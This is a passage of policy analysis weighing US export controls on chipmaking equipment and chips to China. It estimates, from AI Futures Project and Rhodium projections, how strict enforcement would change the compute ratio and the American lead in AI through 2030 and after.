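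Controls on chipmaking equipment directly hinder China's efforts to make its own chips. They limit how many chips Huawei can make, whereas a ban on selling finished chips to China creates demand for Huawei's products. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and thinks strict enforcement extended to key equipment and components could delay independence until the late 2030s. It gives no calculation for these dates.

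Rhodium's projections for 2030 can be used to estimate the trade-off. Suppose China's chip production would grow rapidly under strict enforcement but stay weak if Washington kept renting compute to Chinese companies. Enforcement would then raise the compute ratio in 2027 from 7 to 12, which adds 2.6 months to the lag at the example rates. By 2030 the ratio would be 5 under either policy, and enforcement would no longer add to the lag. If production stayed weak even under enforcement, the ratio in 2030 would be 17 instead of 5, and the lag would be almost six months longer.

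So even on assumptions that favour the opponents, the American lead in 2030 would be at least as long under the controls as under open access. The opponents' case depends on the years after 2030, when China would have an industry that Washington could no longer cut off. Supporters of tight controls accept that risk because they expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, and they want the longest possible American lead when that happens. Huang and others who see this as one more step in ordinary AI development have less reason to give up the Chinese market for a few more months of lead.
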